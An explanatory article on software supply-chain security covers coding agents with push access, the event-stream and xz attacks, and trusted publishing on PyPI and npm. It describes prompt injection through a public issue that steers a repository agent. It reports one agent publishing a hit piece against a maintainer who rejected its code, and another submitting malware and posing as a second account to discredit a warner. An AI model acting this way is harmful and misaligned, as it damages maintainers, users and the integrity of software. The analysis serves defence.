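# Coding agents with push access and the security of software publishing

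## How a code change becomes an installed package

Software developers rarely write all of the code in their programs. For common jobs, such as reading dates or compressing files, they install packages, which are bundles of code that other people maintain. A tool on the developer's machine downloads each package from a registry. The main registry for JavaScript is npm, and the main one for Python is PyPI. GitHub, which runs npm and hosts the source code of many of these projects, says developers publish more than 30,000 packages a day on npm alone.

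For a long time, maintainers published a package by logging in to the registry and uploading it. Many projects now use a script that uploads the package automatically when someone makes a certain kind of change to the project's repository, the shared store of its files and their history. Some of those changes now come from coding agents, AI systems that edit code, run commands and act on a repository with some autonomy. If permission to change the repository is enough to trigger a release, an agent with that permission can trigger one.

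Pocketdate is an invented Python library that finds dates in ordinary text. Two people, Ines and Rafal, maintain it, and a few thousand other projects install it. Its repository is on GitHub, in an organisation account they both administer. They have given a coding agent permission to write to the repository so that it can fix small bugs while they are at their day jobs. Whenever someone marks a new version in the repository, that version is automatically published to PyPI.

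### Edit, commit and push

A user notices that Pocketdate misreads 29 February and reports it as an issue, an entry in the repository's public list of problems and suggestions. Anyone can open an issue on a public repository. Rafal assigns this one to the agent, which reads the report and the relevant code, then starts a branch, a parallel version of the repository where changes don't affect the main version. The agent corrects the function and saves the correction as a commit, a set of changes with a unique ID and a record of who made it and when. Then it pushes the commit, which means sending it to the copy of the repository on GitHub.

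Commercial agents can already make and push code changes. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes one that researches a repository, plans a change, creates the branch, writes the commit messages and pushes. Until March 2026, using this agent required opening a pull request for others to review. According to GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026), it can now work on a branch without one.

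At this step Ines and Rafal are trusting both the agent and whatever it reads. Trusting what it reads exposes them to prompt injection, in which an agent reads text as data but follows it as an instruction. The stranger who wrote the issue has no permission to change Pocketdate's code, but could change it through the agent, which has that permission and has just read the issue.

GitHub accepts the push because the agent presents a credential. This may be an access token (which stands in for a password), a cryptographic key, or a token belonging to a GitHub App, a program with its own identity. The choice of credential affects what the maintainers see afterwards. GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* explains that when a push starts an automated job, the log names the account that pushed, not the author of the commit. If the push used a deploy key, which belongs to one repository and to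 no particular person, the log names the administrator who verified the key. For example, if Pocketdate's agent pushed with a deploy key that Ines verified last year, the log would name Ines.

The permission itself goes by the name of push access, or write access; GitHub treats the two as synonyms. Either name undersells it. In the table of permissions in GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*, the Write role is the lowest one that can push, and it brings a good deal more. Its holder can:

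- approve and merge other people's changes;
- create and edit releases;
- create, edit and run the repository's automated jobs;
- create, replace and delete the passwords and keys that those jobs use.

Pushing directly to a protected branch, where an administrator has turned on extra rules, requires the Maintain role. Only an administrator can change those rules. Pocketdate's agent has the Write role because Ines and Rafal wanted it to push and Write is the lowest role that allows that.

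### Pull request, review and merge

The agent now opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its branch into the main one. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the proposal's page shows the changed lines, a discussion and the results of automated checks, and a collaborator can merge it once the required reviews and checks are complete. Ines and Rafal have protected Pocketdate's main branch, so a merge there needs an approving review. Rafal reads the eleven changed lines, approves them and merges them using his own GitHub login. At this point the project relies on his attention. It also relies on the maintainers to ensure that a person does the review, because the agent's role in GitHub's table includes the right to approve.

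The automated checks are workflows, which are scripted jobs that GitHub runs when an event occurs in the repository, such as a push or a new pull request. A workflow runs on a server called a runner. If GitHub hosts the runner, it is a fresh virtual machine each time. Some workflows need a secret, which is a stored value such as a password for another service. GitHub gives a workflow a secret only if the secret is named in the workflow's file.

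GitHub treats outsiders and insiders differently here. An outsider who wants to fix Pocketdate works in a fork, a personal copy of the repository, and proposes the change from there. Checks on that proposal ordinarily run without the project's secrets and with a read-only token, and a first-time contributor may need a maintainer's approval before they run. These limits on forks do not apply to the agent, because it has push access and works on a branch inside the repository, even when the idea for the change came from a stranger's issue.

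### Tag, workflow and build

After the fix is merged, it still has to be released. To do this, someone attaches a tag, a named marker such as "v2.4.1", to a commit and pushes the tag. Like other events, this push can trigger a workflow.

Pocketdate's release workflow follows the Python Packaging User Guide's *Publishing package distribution releases using GitHub Actions CI/CD workflows*, the standard instructions for Python projects. One job builds the package, and a second uploads it to PyPI if the push was a tag. The workflow doesn't check who pushed the tag or whether anyone reviewed the tagged commit. The guide therefore requires maintainers to set up manual approval for each run of the PyPI job. Pocketdate's two maintainers, Ines and Rafal, skipped this step because they release often and found the extra click a nuisance. The protection on the main branch doesn't cover tags. GitHub has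 separate rules for those, and the maintainers have never written one. As a result, anyone with push access can publish a release by pushing a tag.

The workflow is also a file in the repository, so anyone allowed to edit its files can propose or make changes to the project's release instructions, subject to the rules on protected branches.

Whether an agent's push starts the release depends on which token the agent uses. GitHub gives every workflow job a token that expires when the job finishes or reaches a time limit. A push made with that token does not start another workflow, but a push made with a GitHub App's token or a person's access token does. GitHub's *Trigger a workflow* recommends those tokens to people who want a push to start a workflow. So an agent that runs inside a workflow and uses the job's token could push a version tag to Pocketdate without causing a release. If the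 agent used Rafal's personal token instead, pushing the same tag would publish the release to PyPI. This restriction should not be relied on as a safeguard, because GitHub's stated purpose for it is to stop workflows from accidentally triggering each other in a loop, and it exempts two kinds of event, both of them explicit requests to run something.

Once the workflow starts, the runner fetches the tagged code, installs Python and a build tool, and packs the library into the files that users will download. The project now trusts GitHub's machines, whoever wrote any ready-made steps that the workflow uses, and its dependencies, which are the other packages that Pocketdate or its build needs. Each dependency has maintainers, a repository, a release process and dependencies of its own. SLSA, an open specification for grading how well projects protect their builds and source code, treats the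 problem as recursive because every dependency brings the full list of threats with it.

The build cache is another input, and most maintainers never look at it. A workflow run can store downloaded or partly built files there to save time in later runs. GitHub controls access to a cache by branch or tag, regardless of which workflow saved the files, so a release job can pick up files left by a different job. GitHub's *Dependency caching* advises developers to treat restored files as untrusted input. In June 2026, GitHub also stopped less trusted kinds of workflow run from writing to the shared cache, though they can still read it.

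### Upload and installation

The finished files go to PyPI, which decides whether to accept them. Pocketdate uses trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts a release because a named workflow proves its identity, with no stored password. A registry can also show provenance, a signed record of where the package was built, from what source and by which workflow. Trusted publishing and provenance concern a package's origin, not whether its code is harmless. Registries check for harmful code separately, as far as they can. GitHub scans every package version on npm for malware, and a person confirms each detection before GitHub acts on it. It finds malicious code in hundreds of new packages every day.

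Users need no credential to install a public package. They or their automated build run one command, which installs the new version and its dependencies. Many people who receive Pocketdate have never heard of it and get it only because a larger package they requested depends on it. All these users rely on every earlier step having gone well, but few could check any of those steps.

Third-party code can run before anyone uses the library. For years, npm packages could include scripts that ran automatically during installation, with the rights of the person installing them. Version 12 of the npm tool, released in July 2026, blocks these scripts in dependencies unless the user explicitly allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). The change does not affect code in the library itself, which runs when a program calls it.

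Waiting to install a new release also offers some protection, because somebody else may notice a bad version first. Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, has by default waited until a release is at least three days old before suggesting it, except for security fixes. The delay doesn't apply when a user installs the newest version by hand.

### Releases by hand and releases by event

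Ten years ago Ines would have built Pocketdate on her laptop, logged in to the registry and uploaded the file. If she used two-factor login, she would also have had to confirm her identity a second way, for instance with a physical security key, so a stolen password alone would not have been enough to publish. Developers can still publish like this. Since December 2025, a maintainer who logs in to npm from the command line gets a two-hour session and has to supply the second factor to publish during it (GitHub, *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available*, 2025). With the older method, the safety of a release depended on the state of one laptop, and nothing linked the uploaded file to the code in the repository, but a release did need a person who intended to make one.

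A script cannot touch a security key, so npm provided tokens that can publish without a second factor. npm's *Requiring 2FA for package publishing and settings modification* recommends them for automated workflows, and projects stored them among their repository's secrets. GitHub is now withdrawing this option in stages. Under its *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026), the tokens can no longer add maintainers or create further tokens, and from about January 2027 they will not be able to publish directly. They will still be able to submit a release for a maintainer to approve with a second factor.

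A stored registry token was already a weak barrier to publishing before trusted publishing replaced it. People with push access can edit workflows, and workflows can use the repository's secrets, so the right to change the repository often carried the right to publish well before anyone gave an agent push access. The exception was projects that used a setting, described in GitHub's *Secrets*, that withholds a secret until a named reviewer approves the job. Trusted publishing improves security by removing a credential that a thief could copy and use from anywhere, but the event in the repository still starts the release.

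This means that three parties, Ines, Rafal and the agent, can publish a new version of Pocketdate by pushing a tag. PyPI does not require a second factor from any of them when the package arrives. Releases made this way no longer pass through the two maintainers' PyPI accounts, so securing those accounts does not protect them. The agent can publish even though it has never had a PyPI account.

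## event-stream and xz, two attacks by trusted maintainers

Ines and Rafal let their agent publish Pocketdate because they wanted help with it. Years before coding agents existed, volunteers were giving strangers the same power for the same reason, and at least two of those strangers were attackers. In 2018 someone took over event-stream, a small JavaScript package, to steal Bitcoin from users of a particular wallet. Between 2021 and 2024 someone using the name Jia Tan helped run xz, a compression project that many Linux systems rely on, and then hid a backdoor in it.

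### A stranger offers to help with event-stream

event-stream helps JavaScript programs handle data that arrives a piece at a time. Dominic Tarr wrote it in about 2011 and went on to own 422 packages on npm, according to Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018). By 2018 Tarr had moved on to other things, and the latest regular release was two years old. Plenty of people still used it. Snyk, a security company, counted 3,931 packages that depended on event-stream, and Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident*, put its downloads at about two million a week.

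In August 2018 an npm user called Antonio Macias published a harmless package, flatmap-stream, with a function that event-stream lacked. Somebody had asked for this function on event-stream's issue list in 2015, and Tarr had replied that a contribution would be welcome. Snyk speculates that the attacker found this exchange and based the plan on it. Within a month, a GitHub user called right9ctrl offered to help Tarr with event-stream and proposed adding the function by making flatmap-stream a dependency. Tarr accepted, made right9ctrl a contributor to the repository and gave them full publishing rights on npm.

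It isn't clear how much right9ctrl had done before Tarr handed over the project. *The event-stream vulnerability*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of attacks, describes a series of meaningful contributions that eventually won Tarr's trust. The timelines from Snyk and from Arvanitis and colleagues both put the hand-over first, followed on 4 and 5 September by five small edits, which included some usage examples and the removal of a stray space. If those timelines are correct, right9ctrl only had to offer help to be given the project.

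Tarr explained the decision in his *statement on event-stream compromise* (2018). He had shared publishing rights with other people before, as npm authors commonly did, and right9ctrl "looked like someone who was actually trying to help me". He had written the package for fun and given it away. By 2018 he no longer used it, and maintaining it brought him nothing. He wrote that a package is a kind of property that its owner can transfer but can't sell or rent, yet the owner is still responsible for it. He suggested that users either pay maintainers or help with maintenance, and he preferred the second.

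### The wallet and the warning message

On 9 September right9ctrl added flatmap-stream, which was still harmless, as a dependency and released event-stream 3.3.6. A week later right9ctrl removed it and released version 4.0.0, so anyone who inspected the newest event-stream would have found nothing odd. But many projects had set npm to accept any compatible update to version 3.3.5. For them npm installed 3.3.6 rather than 4.0.0, because a change in the first number marks a version as possibly incompatible.

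The harmful code arrived on 5 October in a new version of flatmap-stream. Because event-stream 3.3.6 accepted compatible updates to flatmap-stream, each fresh installation now fetched the new version without any change to event-stream itself.

The target was Copay, a Bitcoin wallet. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) explains that the code had no effect anywhere else, so most developers who installed it were unharmed. When Copay's developers built a release of their app, the code inserted itself into that release. A line-by-line analysis by Arvanitis and colleagues found that, on a customer's device, the code sent account credentials to the attacker's server whatever the balance, but sent private keys only for accounts with more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. npm had described the threshold as applying to both. Copay at first said that no public release contained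 the code, but later confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 did.

The attack was discovered because the attacker made the mistake of using an old encryption function that the makers of Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, had marked for retirement. On 29 October, a developer named Jayden Seric noticed a warning about it while using nodemon, a programming tool that depended on event-stream, and reported it to nodemon's maintainers as an oddity. Three weeks later, another user suspected an attack and said so on event-stream's issue list. The news spread on 26 November, and npm removed the bad versions that day, 52 days after the harmful code first appeared. Snyk estimates that there had been 8 million downloads by then, and thinks the attack would probably have gone on for a long time without the warning.

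Tarr could not have removed the bad release himself. He no longer had publishing rights to his own package, and npm had to take ownership of it.

### Jia Tan and the xz mailing list

XZ Utils is a set of tools for compressing files. It includes liblzma, a library that other programs load to read or write compressed data. Lasse Collin had maintained the project since 2009, unpaid and for most of that time alone. The project's chat channel had about ten active members, according to *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025), which reconstructs the attack from commits, emails and GitHub records.

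Jia Tan first wrote to the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021, with a patch that added a settings file for text editors. Tan then sent other small patches, and Collin first merged one in February 2022. The programmer Russ Cox lists them by date in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), and thinks these early patches look fine even in retrospect. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024), written within weeks of the backdoor's discovery, also found nothing known to be malicious in Tan's first contributions and concluded that their purpose was to build trust.

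The complaints began in April 2022, when someone signing as Jigar Kumar wrote to the mailing list that patches sat there for years, although Collin had already merged four of Tan's. In May someone signing as Dennis Ens asked whether the Java version of xz still had a maintainer. Collin apologised for being slow and mentioned that Tan might take on a bigger role. In June Kumar wrote, "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer." Collin replied that he hadn't lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, and that xz was an unpaid hobby. Ens expressed sympathy and asked why Collin didn't pass the project on. By 29 June Collin had told the list that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

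Cox believes that Kumar and Ens were probably invented to push Collin into giving Tan more control. The journalist Brian Krebs had noticed that many of the email addresses involved appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Przymus and Durieux counted eight new names on the mailing list during this phase, six of them active only then, but found no direct link between other accounts and the attacker. The evidence for a coordinated campaign is therefore the pattern of account activity, which is hard to explain otherwise for Kumar and Ens, who kept asking Collin to step aside.

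Collin gave Tan access in steps. In November 2022 he changed the address for bug reports so that they reached both of them. On 30 December Tan merged a batch of changes directly into the repository, which is the first firm evidence that Tan had write access. Collin built his last release in January 2023, and Tan built the next one on 18 March, almost seventeen months after that first patch. These dates are Cox's; Przymus and Durieux place Tan's first release in December 2022.

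Tan also took over routine work, writing release announcements, answering questions, maintaining the automated checks and later moving the project's website to a place they controlled. They arranged for oss-fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs by feeding them unexpected input, to send them any bugs it found in xz. In June 2023 an otherwise unknown contributor, Hans Jansen, submitted a speed improvement that used a mechanism for choosing functions when a program starts. The backdoor would later depend on this mechanism. Tan merged the change and in July turned the mechanism off in Google's tests, giving a technical reason that may have been genuine.

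*Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) attributes more than 500 patches across several GitHub projects to Tan. Przymus and Durieux found that most of Tan's work in xz itself was documentation and translation. Such work attracts little scrutiny but makes a contributor look busy and dependable. Only eight of Tan's commits were malicious.

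### What was in the release archive

Tan added the main part of the backdoor to the repository on 23 February 2024, disguised as test data. A compression project needs damaged and unusual compressed files to test its code, and people can't read those files the way they read source code. Xz had kept a folder of them since long before Tan arrived.

The other part never went into the repository. Like many older projects, xz published each release as an archive, or tarball, of source files that a maintainer prepared and signed. Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora built their packages from it. Such an archive usually contains some generated files that the repository lacks, so a difference between the two looks normal. On 24 February Tan published version 5.6.0 with an altered build script in its archive. When a distribution built its package, the script retrieved the hidden code from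 the test data and added it to the library. In his statement *xz backdoor*, Collin calls the test files harmless without this trigger. Building xz from the repository therefore produced a clean library, and a person reading every commit would have seen only some new test files.

On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads liblzma indirectly. On those systems, the backdoor would have let anyone with a particular private key run commands on the server without logging in.

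Tan then tried to get Linux distributions to adopt the release. They emailed a Fedora developer about updating, and in late March Hans Jansen reappeared to ask Debian for the newest version, with support from more previously unseen addresses. The attacker may have been in a hurry. On 29 February a developer had proposed a change to another Linux component that would have stopped the login program from loading liblzma, and Cox reports a suggestion by the security researcher Kevin Beaumont that the attacker sped up after learning of this plan. Przymus and Durieux connect the timing with upcoming releases of Red Hat and Debian, which would also fit the dates.

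### Half a second

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor while investigating other problems. Remote logins on his Debian test systems were using too much processor time, and a memory-error checker was reporting errors in liblzma. With the new library installed, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. In his public message, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) wrote that he was not a security researcher and that he had first suspected Debian's package before realising that the fault lay in xz's own releases. He warned Debian and other distributions privately on 28 March and posted the message the next day.

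Red Hat's testers had run into errors from the same code on 4 March. Tan treated them as ordinary bugs, committed what looked like a fix, and on 9 March released version 5.6.1 with a revised backdoor that no longer caused them.

The backdoored versions had been out for just over a month when Freund reported them. Few distributions had adopted them, mostly in pre-release editions, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor. Collin then had to review almost three years of commits. Cox calls xz apparently the first serious known attack of its kind on widely used open-source software, but event-stream could fairly be called the first, since its malicious code reached the customers of a finished product.

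### The right to change code and the right to publish it

There is no sign of a stolen password in either case. Freund considered whether someone had broken into Tan's computer but thought it unlikely, because Tan had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists. The attackers used their own accounts, with permissions that the previous maintainer had granted. Stronger passwords or a second factor would not have stopped them, because they could have supplied both.

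Each attacker obtained two separate rights, one to change the code in the repository and one to publish a release. Tarr handed over both together. Collin gave Tan write access first, and Tan built a release about eleven weeks later.

The xz attack needed both write access and the right to prepare releases. Tan used write access to store the hidden code among the test files, where it did nothing, and the right to prepare releases to add the script that activated it. In event-stream, the attacker used write access to make a single visible change, adding the dependency flatmap-stream, and publishing rights to release that change to users. The harmful code came from flatmap-stream, a package that Tarr had never controlled. According to CNCF's entry, flatmap-stream's files on GitHub looked innocent enough, so reading the public repository would have been little help there either.

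At Pocketdate, the right to push includes the right to publish, because a pushed tag publishes a release. One advantage is that a pipeline that builds only from the repository would have forced Tan to commit the altered script where Collin might have seen it, and a provenance record could have shown whether a release came from that pipeline. The drawback is that a new contributor with push access can publish from the first day. When the two rights were separate, Collin could let Tan merge changes and still build the releases himself, as he did in January 2023.

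### Agents that contribute under personas

Tan spent twenty-nine months on xz, from the first patch to the attack's discovery. Few attackers would be willing to do that by hand for one target. Software could do much of the work, and it already did some of it for Tan. Przymus and Durieux found that Tan used a grammar checker to find mistakes worth fixing, and that many of the translations looked automatically generated. They expect language models to make this kind of credibility easier to build. They propose, among other things, crediting automated changes to the tool that made them, so that no persona gains standing from the work, though this depends on contributors admitting which tool they used.

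An agent was openly building such a record by February 2026. Nolan Lawson, who maintains the PouchDB database and works for the security company Socket, received an email from "Kai Gritun". The sender introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent, listed six or more merged pull requests on OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running agents, and offered to contribute to important projects. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports that Socket calls this "reputation farming" and thinks it could prepare the ground for supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they install. Socket reported no malicious code, and the contributions were real improvements that had passed human review. The agent was also advertising paid help with OpenClaw, so the reputation may have been meant to attract customers.

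AI agents can also put pressure on maintainers. In the same month, an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun sent a pull request to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, closed the request. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, and that he had written up this task so that a beginner could learn from it. The agent published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and linked to it in the discussion. Willison (2026) quotes Shambaugh describing the episode as an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper". About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side.

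It is uncertain how far the agent acted alone. Its GitHub activity ran day and night for 59 hours, and the post appeared eight hours in. In a forensic follow-up, Shambaugh treats this as good evidence that no person was at the keyboard. The operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. They had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, answered its messages in five to ten words, and said they neither ordered the post nor read it beforehand. In his post on the operator's account, Shambaugh gives 75% odds that the agent wrote the attack on its own, 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that there was no agent and a person was pretending to be one.

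The resemblance to xz is limited, and neither Rathbun nor Gritun carried out an xz-style attack. Kumar and Ens wanted Collin to hand the project over to someone else. Rathbun wanted one change merged, and Shambaugh reports no hidden code in it and no request for access. The matplotlib maintainers later decided the change wasn't worth having because the speed gain was too fragile and varied between machines.

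In a closer case from July 2026, an agent that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing sent a pull request containing malware to myNetwork, a real open-source project on GitHub (SC Media, 2026). Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer, and the agent then posted from a second account to discredit him. The agent combined harmful code with an invented bystander, and Kumar and Ens also appear to have been invented. But the attack was much quicker than Tan's, lasting only from 25 to 28 July, and an outsider recognised the malware by looking at the pull request.

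Some projects have responded with rules. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a study of AI policies in popular open-source projects, found that projects may welcome AI-assisted contributions but refuse those from fully autonomous agents. At least one project, however, has replaced a ban on AI-generated pull requests with guidance for agents. A ban works best on agents that identify themselves, as Gritun and Rathbun both did, but someone preparing a long attack would have no reason to disclose that they were using an agent. *Beneath the Mask* (2025), which examines whether contribution data can expose a malicious persona, noted that nobody had yet tried to automate the search for behaviour like Tan's in other projects. The search may be difficult, since even in hindsight Przymus and Durieux could find little to distinguish Tan's record from a skilled enthusiast's.

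Meanwhile, maintainers have less time to review contributions. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes volunteers whose inboxes are filling with AI-written security reports, many of them vague or wrong. Tarr and Collin both accepted help when they were short of time or interest. A maintainer with a few hundred such reports to answer would have more reason than they did to accept a capable stranger's help.

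### Agents that already have access

All of this concerns outsiders who have to earn access. Tan did fourteen months of useful work before getting write access to xz, whereas Pocketdate's agent had write access the day Ines and Rafal installed it. An attacker who manages to steer that agent doesn't need to contribute patches and translations or send emails from invented colleagues.

An installed agent is safer than a human co-maintainer in one respect, because Ines and Rafal still own the project and can revoke the agent's access in a few minutes, whereas Tarr had lost the right to publish his own package. But they first have to notice that something is wrong, and the agent's past behaviour may not help them. Tan's good record was misleading because the person behind it was planning an attack. Even without such a plan, an agent with a good record can follow a stranger's instructions in the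 next issue it reads.

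## Publishing packages without a stored credential

If someone steers Pocketdate's agent into tagging a bad commit, PyPI will publish the result. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password, because trusted publishing doesn't use one. PyPI instead relies on GitHub to confirm which workflow is running.

### From registration to upload

Ines set this up once, on Pocketdate's settings page at PyPI, by entering the GitHub organisation that owns the repository, the repository's name and the filename of the release workflow, release.yml. She left the optional fourth field empty. It is for an environment, which on GitHub is a named set of extra rules that a job must satisfy before it runs.

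Every release since then has followed the same steps, which PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details* sets out:

1. Someone pushes a version tag, and GitHub starts the release workflow.
2. The workflow builds the package. Its upload job then requests an identity token from GitHub, a short-lived signed statement of which repository and workflow is running. GitHub issues one only if the workflow's file gives the job permission to request it.
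3. The job sends the identity token to PyPI. PyPI verifies GitHub's signature and compares the token's claims, which are the individual facts it contains, with the settings that maintainers have registered.
4. If they match, PyPI sends back an upload token that works for 15 minutes, and only for projects whose settings match.
5. The job uploads the files with that token, and the new version becomes available.

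Identity tokens follow a standard called OpenID Connect, so documentation often calls them OIDC tokens. PyPI's developers could have accepted these tokens for the upload itself, but they added the exchange in step 4, partly to deal with leaks. PyPI's upload tokens all begin with the same few characters, so GitHub can find any that someone has accidentally made public, and PyPI can cancel them. An identity token looks like a random string and is much harder to search for.

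The identity token contains more facts than PyPI needs. For version 2.4.1 of Pocketdate, the main ones would be these:

| Claim | Value for this release | Does PyPI require a particular value? |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (who signed the token) | GitHub | Yes |
| Audience (who the token is for) | PyPI | Yes |
| Repository | Pocketdate's owner and repository name | Yes |
| Owner's permanent ID | A number that GitHub never reassigns | Yes |
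| Workflow | release.yml | Yes |
| Environment | None | Only if the maintainer entered one |
| Branch or tag | v2.4.1 | No |
| Commit | The ID of the tagged commit | No |
| Account that started the run | The agent's account | No |

The issuer and audience claims would be the same for every project that publishes to PyPI from GitHub. Larson, who works for the Python Software Foundation and wrote guidance on trusted publishing, therefore warns registries not to rely on such generic claims alone. The repository and workflow claims tie a release to Pocketdate. If they match, PyPI accepts any branch, commit or account, so it treats a release that the agent starts exactly like one that Ines starts.

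PyPI checks the workflow's filename but not its contents. If someone renames another workflow to the trusted filename, its identity tokens will match as the old one's did, according to PyPI's *Security model and considerations*. An attacker exploited the same weakness at npm in June 2026. Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that the attacker used a maintainer's compromised account to publish more than 30 Red Hat packages from a counterfeit release workflow on temporary branches, without touching the protected main branch.

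CI providers, the services that run a project's workflows, differ in how precisely their tokens identify a job. GitLab's tokens identify only the main pipeline file, so any job that this file starts can obtain the right to publish. With Google Cloud, PyPI trusts a service account, so every program that runs under that account can publish.

### From PyPI to npm

PyPI was the first registry to offer trusted publishing, which PyPI (2023) announced on 20 April 2023. The security company Trail of Bits helped build it, and its *Trusted publishing* (2023) describes a year of work with the registry. Trusted publishing first supported GitHub, and a year later PyPI (2024) added other providers, including GitLab and Google Cloud.

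Other registries took longer. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* dates the launch at RubyGems, the registry for Ruby, to December 2023. crates.io (for Rust) and npm followed in July 2025, and NuGet (for Microsoft's .NET) in September 2025. GitHub opened npm's version to all packages on 31 July 2025 (GitHub, 2025), for projects that run their workflows on GitHub or GitLab, and added CircleCI in April 2026. Swift's package manager still supports only long-lived credentials for registries. On 30 November, *Trusted Publishing in SwiftPM* (Braden, 2026) proposed adding trusted publishing.

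GitHub had meant to let npm's maintainers adopt trusted publishing at their own pace. It changed its mind six weeks after the launch, when a self-copying program called Shai-Hulud spread through compromised maintainer accounts and stole credentials. GitHub removed more than 500 infected packages from npm. That September, it announced that it planned to allow only three ways of publishing: by hand with two-factor authentication, with tokens that expire after seven days, and through trusted publishing.

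The rules that followed were looser than the plan. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) set a default lifetime of seven days for new tokens but let maintainers choose up to 90, where previously there had been no maximum. GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) stopped the creation of "classic" tokens, the older kind, and made a second factor the default for new tokens that can publish. It still let automated workflows bypass the second factor, an option GitHub is now withdrawing. GitHub revoked all remaining classic tokens on 9 December 2025, about five weeks later than first announced.

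There is little data on adoption. Commit's *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing* examined the 27 most-downloaded npm packages in 2026 and found that about half did not use trusted publishing. Commit, which sells package scores, detects trusted publishing by looking for provenance. A project can also produce provenance while publishing with a stored token, so the finding may overstate adoption. The article also says npm introduced the feature in 2023, which is two years too early. In August 2026, InfoQ (2026) described trusted publishing as still optional and unevenly adopted.

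### Repository names that changed hands

Until October 2026, npm's system for publishing packages without a stored credential had a flaw that let some outsiders publish other people's packages with no access to their repositories. The company Bloom Security found the flaw and reported it to GitHub.

npm identified a trusted repository by its name. Names on GitHub can change hands: when an owner renames, transfers or deletes a repository, someone else may be able to claim the old name. GitHub also gives each repository and each owner a permanent number, and it includes both numbers in the identity token. npm did not compare them, as Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, explains. Anyone who claimed an abandoned name could therefore obtain the right to publish the package that still trusted it. Golan Myers, a researcher at Bloom, compared npm's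 check to a lock that opens for whoever now lives at an address, even after the owner has moved out.

The flaw exposed only packages whose maintainers had filled in the trusted publishing form but never published that way, and whose repository name had since become available. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), npm ignored the permanent number only until the repository's first successful release. These unused setups were easy to create because npm didn't check the details when a maintainer saved them, so a spelling mistake showed up only when a release failed.

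Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million combined downloads a month. That averages only several hundred each, so most were probably little used. GitHub already blocks reuse of a repository's name if many people had recently copied the repository, and Myers said that Bloom had excluded these cases from its count. Bloom tested the attack from start to finish on its own package and repositories. The resulting release had a valid provenance record, which correctly named the repository that had taken over the old name.

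GitHub confirmed the report within three days of receiving it on 6 June, but announced a fix only on 2 October. Bloom says GitHub stopped replying on 8 July and left six more messages unanswered. Under the new rule, a trusted publishing configuration expires 48 hours after it is created unless the maintainer publishes with it. According to npm's documentation, the first successful release ties the configuration to the repository's "immutable identity", and a maintainer who later moves to another repository has to start a new 48-hour period. Zorz notes that GitHub hasn't said whether this also covers configurations used to publish before the change. Myers doesn't know whether anyone exploited the flaw.

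The risk was already known, and PyPI calls it account resurrection in its documentation. To guard against it in GitHub projects, PyPI stores the owner's permanent number when a maintainer registers a publisher and checks it at every release. In April 2026, shortly before Bloom's report, GitHub (2026) announced that it would add permanent numbers to the claim that cloud services such as Amazon's and Google's use to recognise a repository, because a new owner of a recycled name might otherwise gain access. According to PyPI's security page, however, if a GitLab user or group disappears and someone creates another with the same name, PyPI will still accept the newcomer's tokens.

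Bloom argues that coding agents make flaws like this more dangerous because they install so many packages. It estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and close to 350 on a developer's. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) adds that Bloom stopped one customer's agent from installing an affected package. The estimates come from Bloom's own customers, and an affected package was not necessarily malicious. But the point about volume is reasonable, because a hijacked package does more damage the more often software installs it without a person looking.

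### What a thief can no longer steal

A thief who copies all of Pocketdate's stored secrets finds no upload token to use from another computer. The maintainers have no token to renew or to paste into the wrong window. GitHub also describes a side benefit. If a package that normally uses trusted publishing suddenly appears without it, other developers take this as a reason to check for stolen credentials.

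An attacker who steals one of the short-lived tokens can still use it until it expires. GitHub overstated the feature's security when npm launched it, writing that its credentials "cannot be exfiltrated or reused". PyPI's security page tells maintainers to protect both the identity token and the upload token, because anyone who intercepts an identity token can exchange it for an upload token until the identity token expires. In May, SLSA (2026) analysed an attack on the TanStack JavaScript libraries in which malicious code took an identity token from a release job while the job was running.

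Switching to trusted publishing doesn't cancel a project's old tokens. npm still accepts the traditional methods alongside it, and advises maintainers to change a separate setting to disallow tokens, then revoke the ones they no longer need. In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, a coding agent, with an npm token that Cline's makers thought they had revoked.

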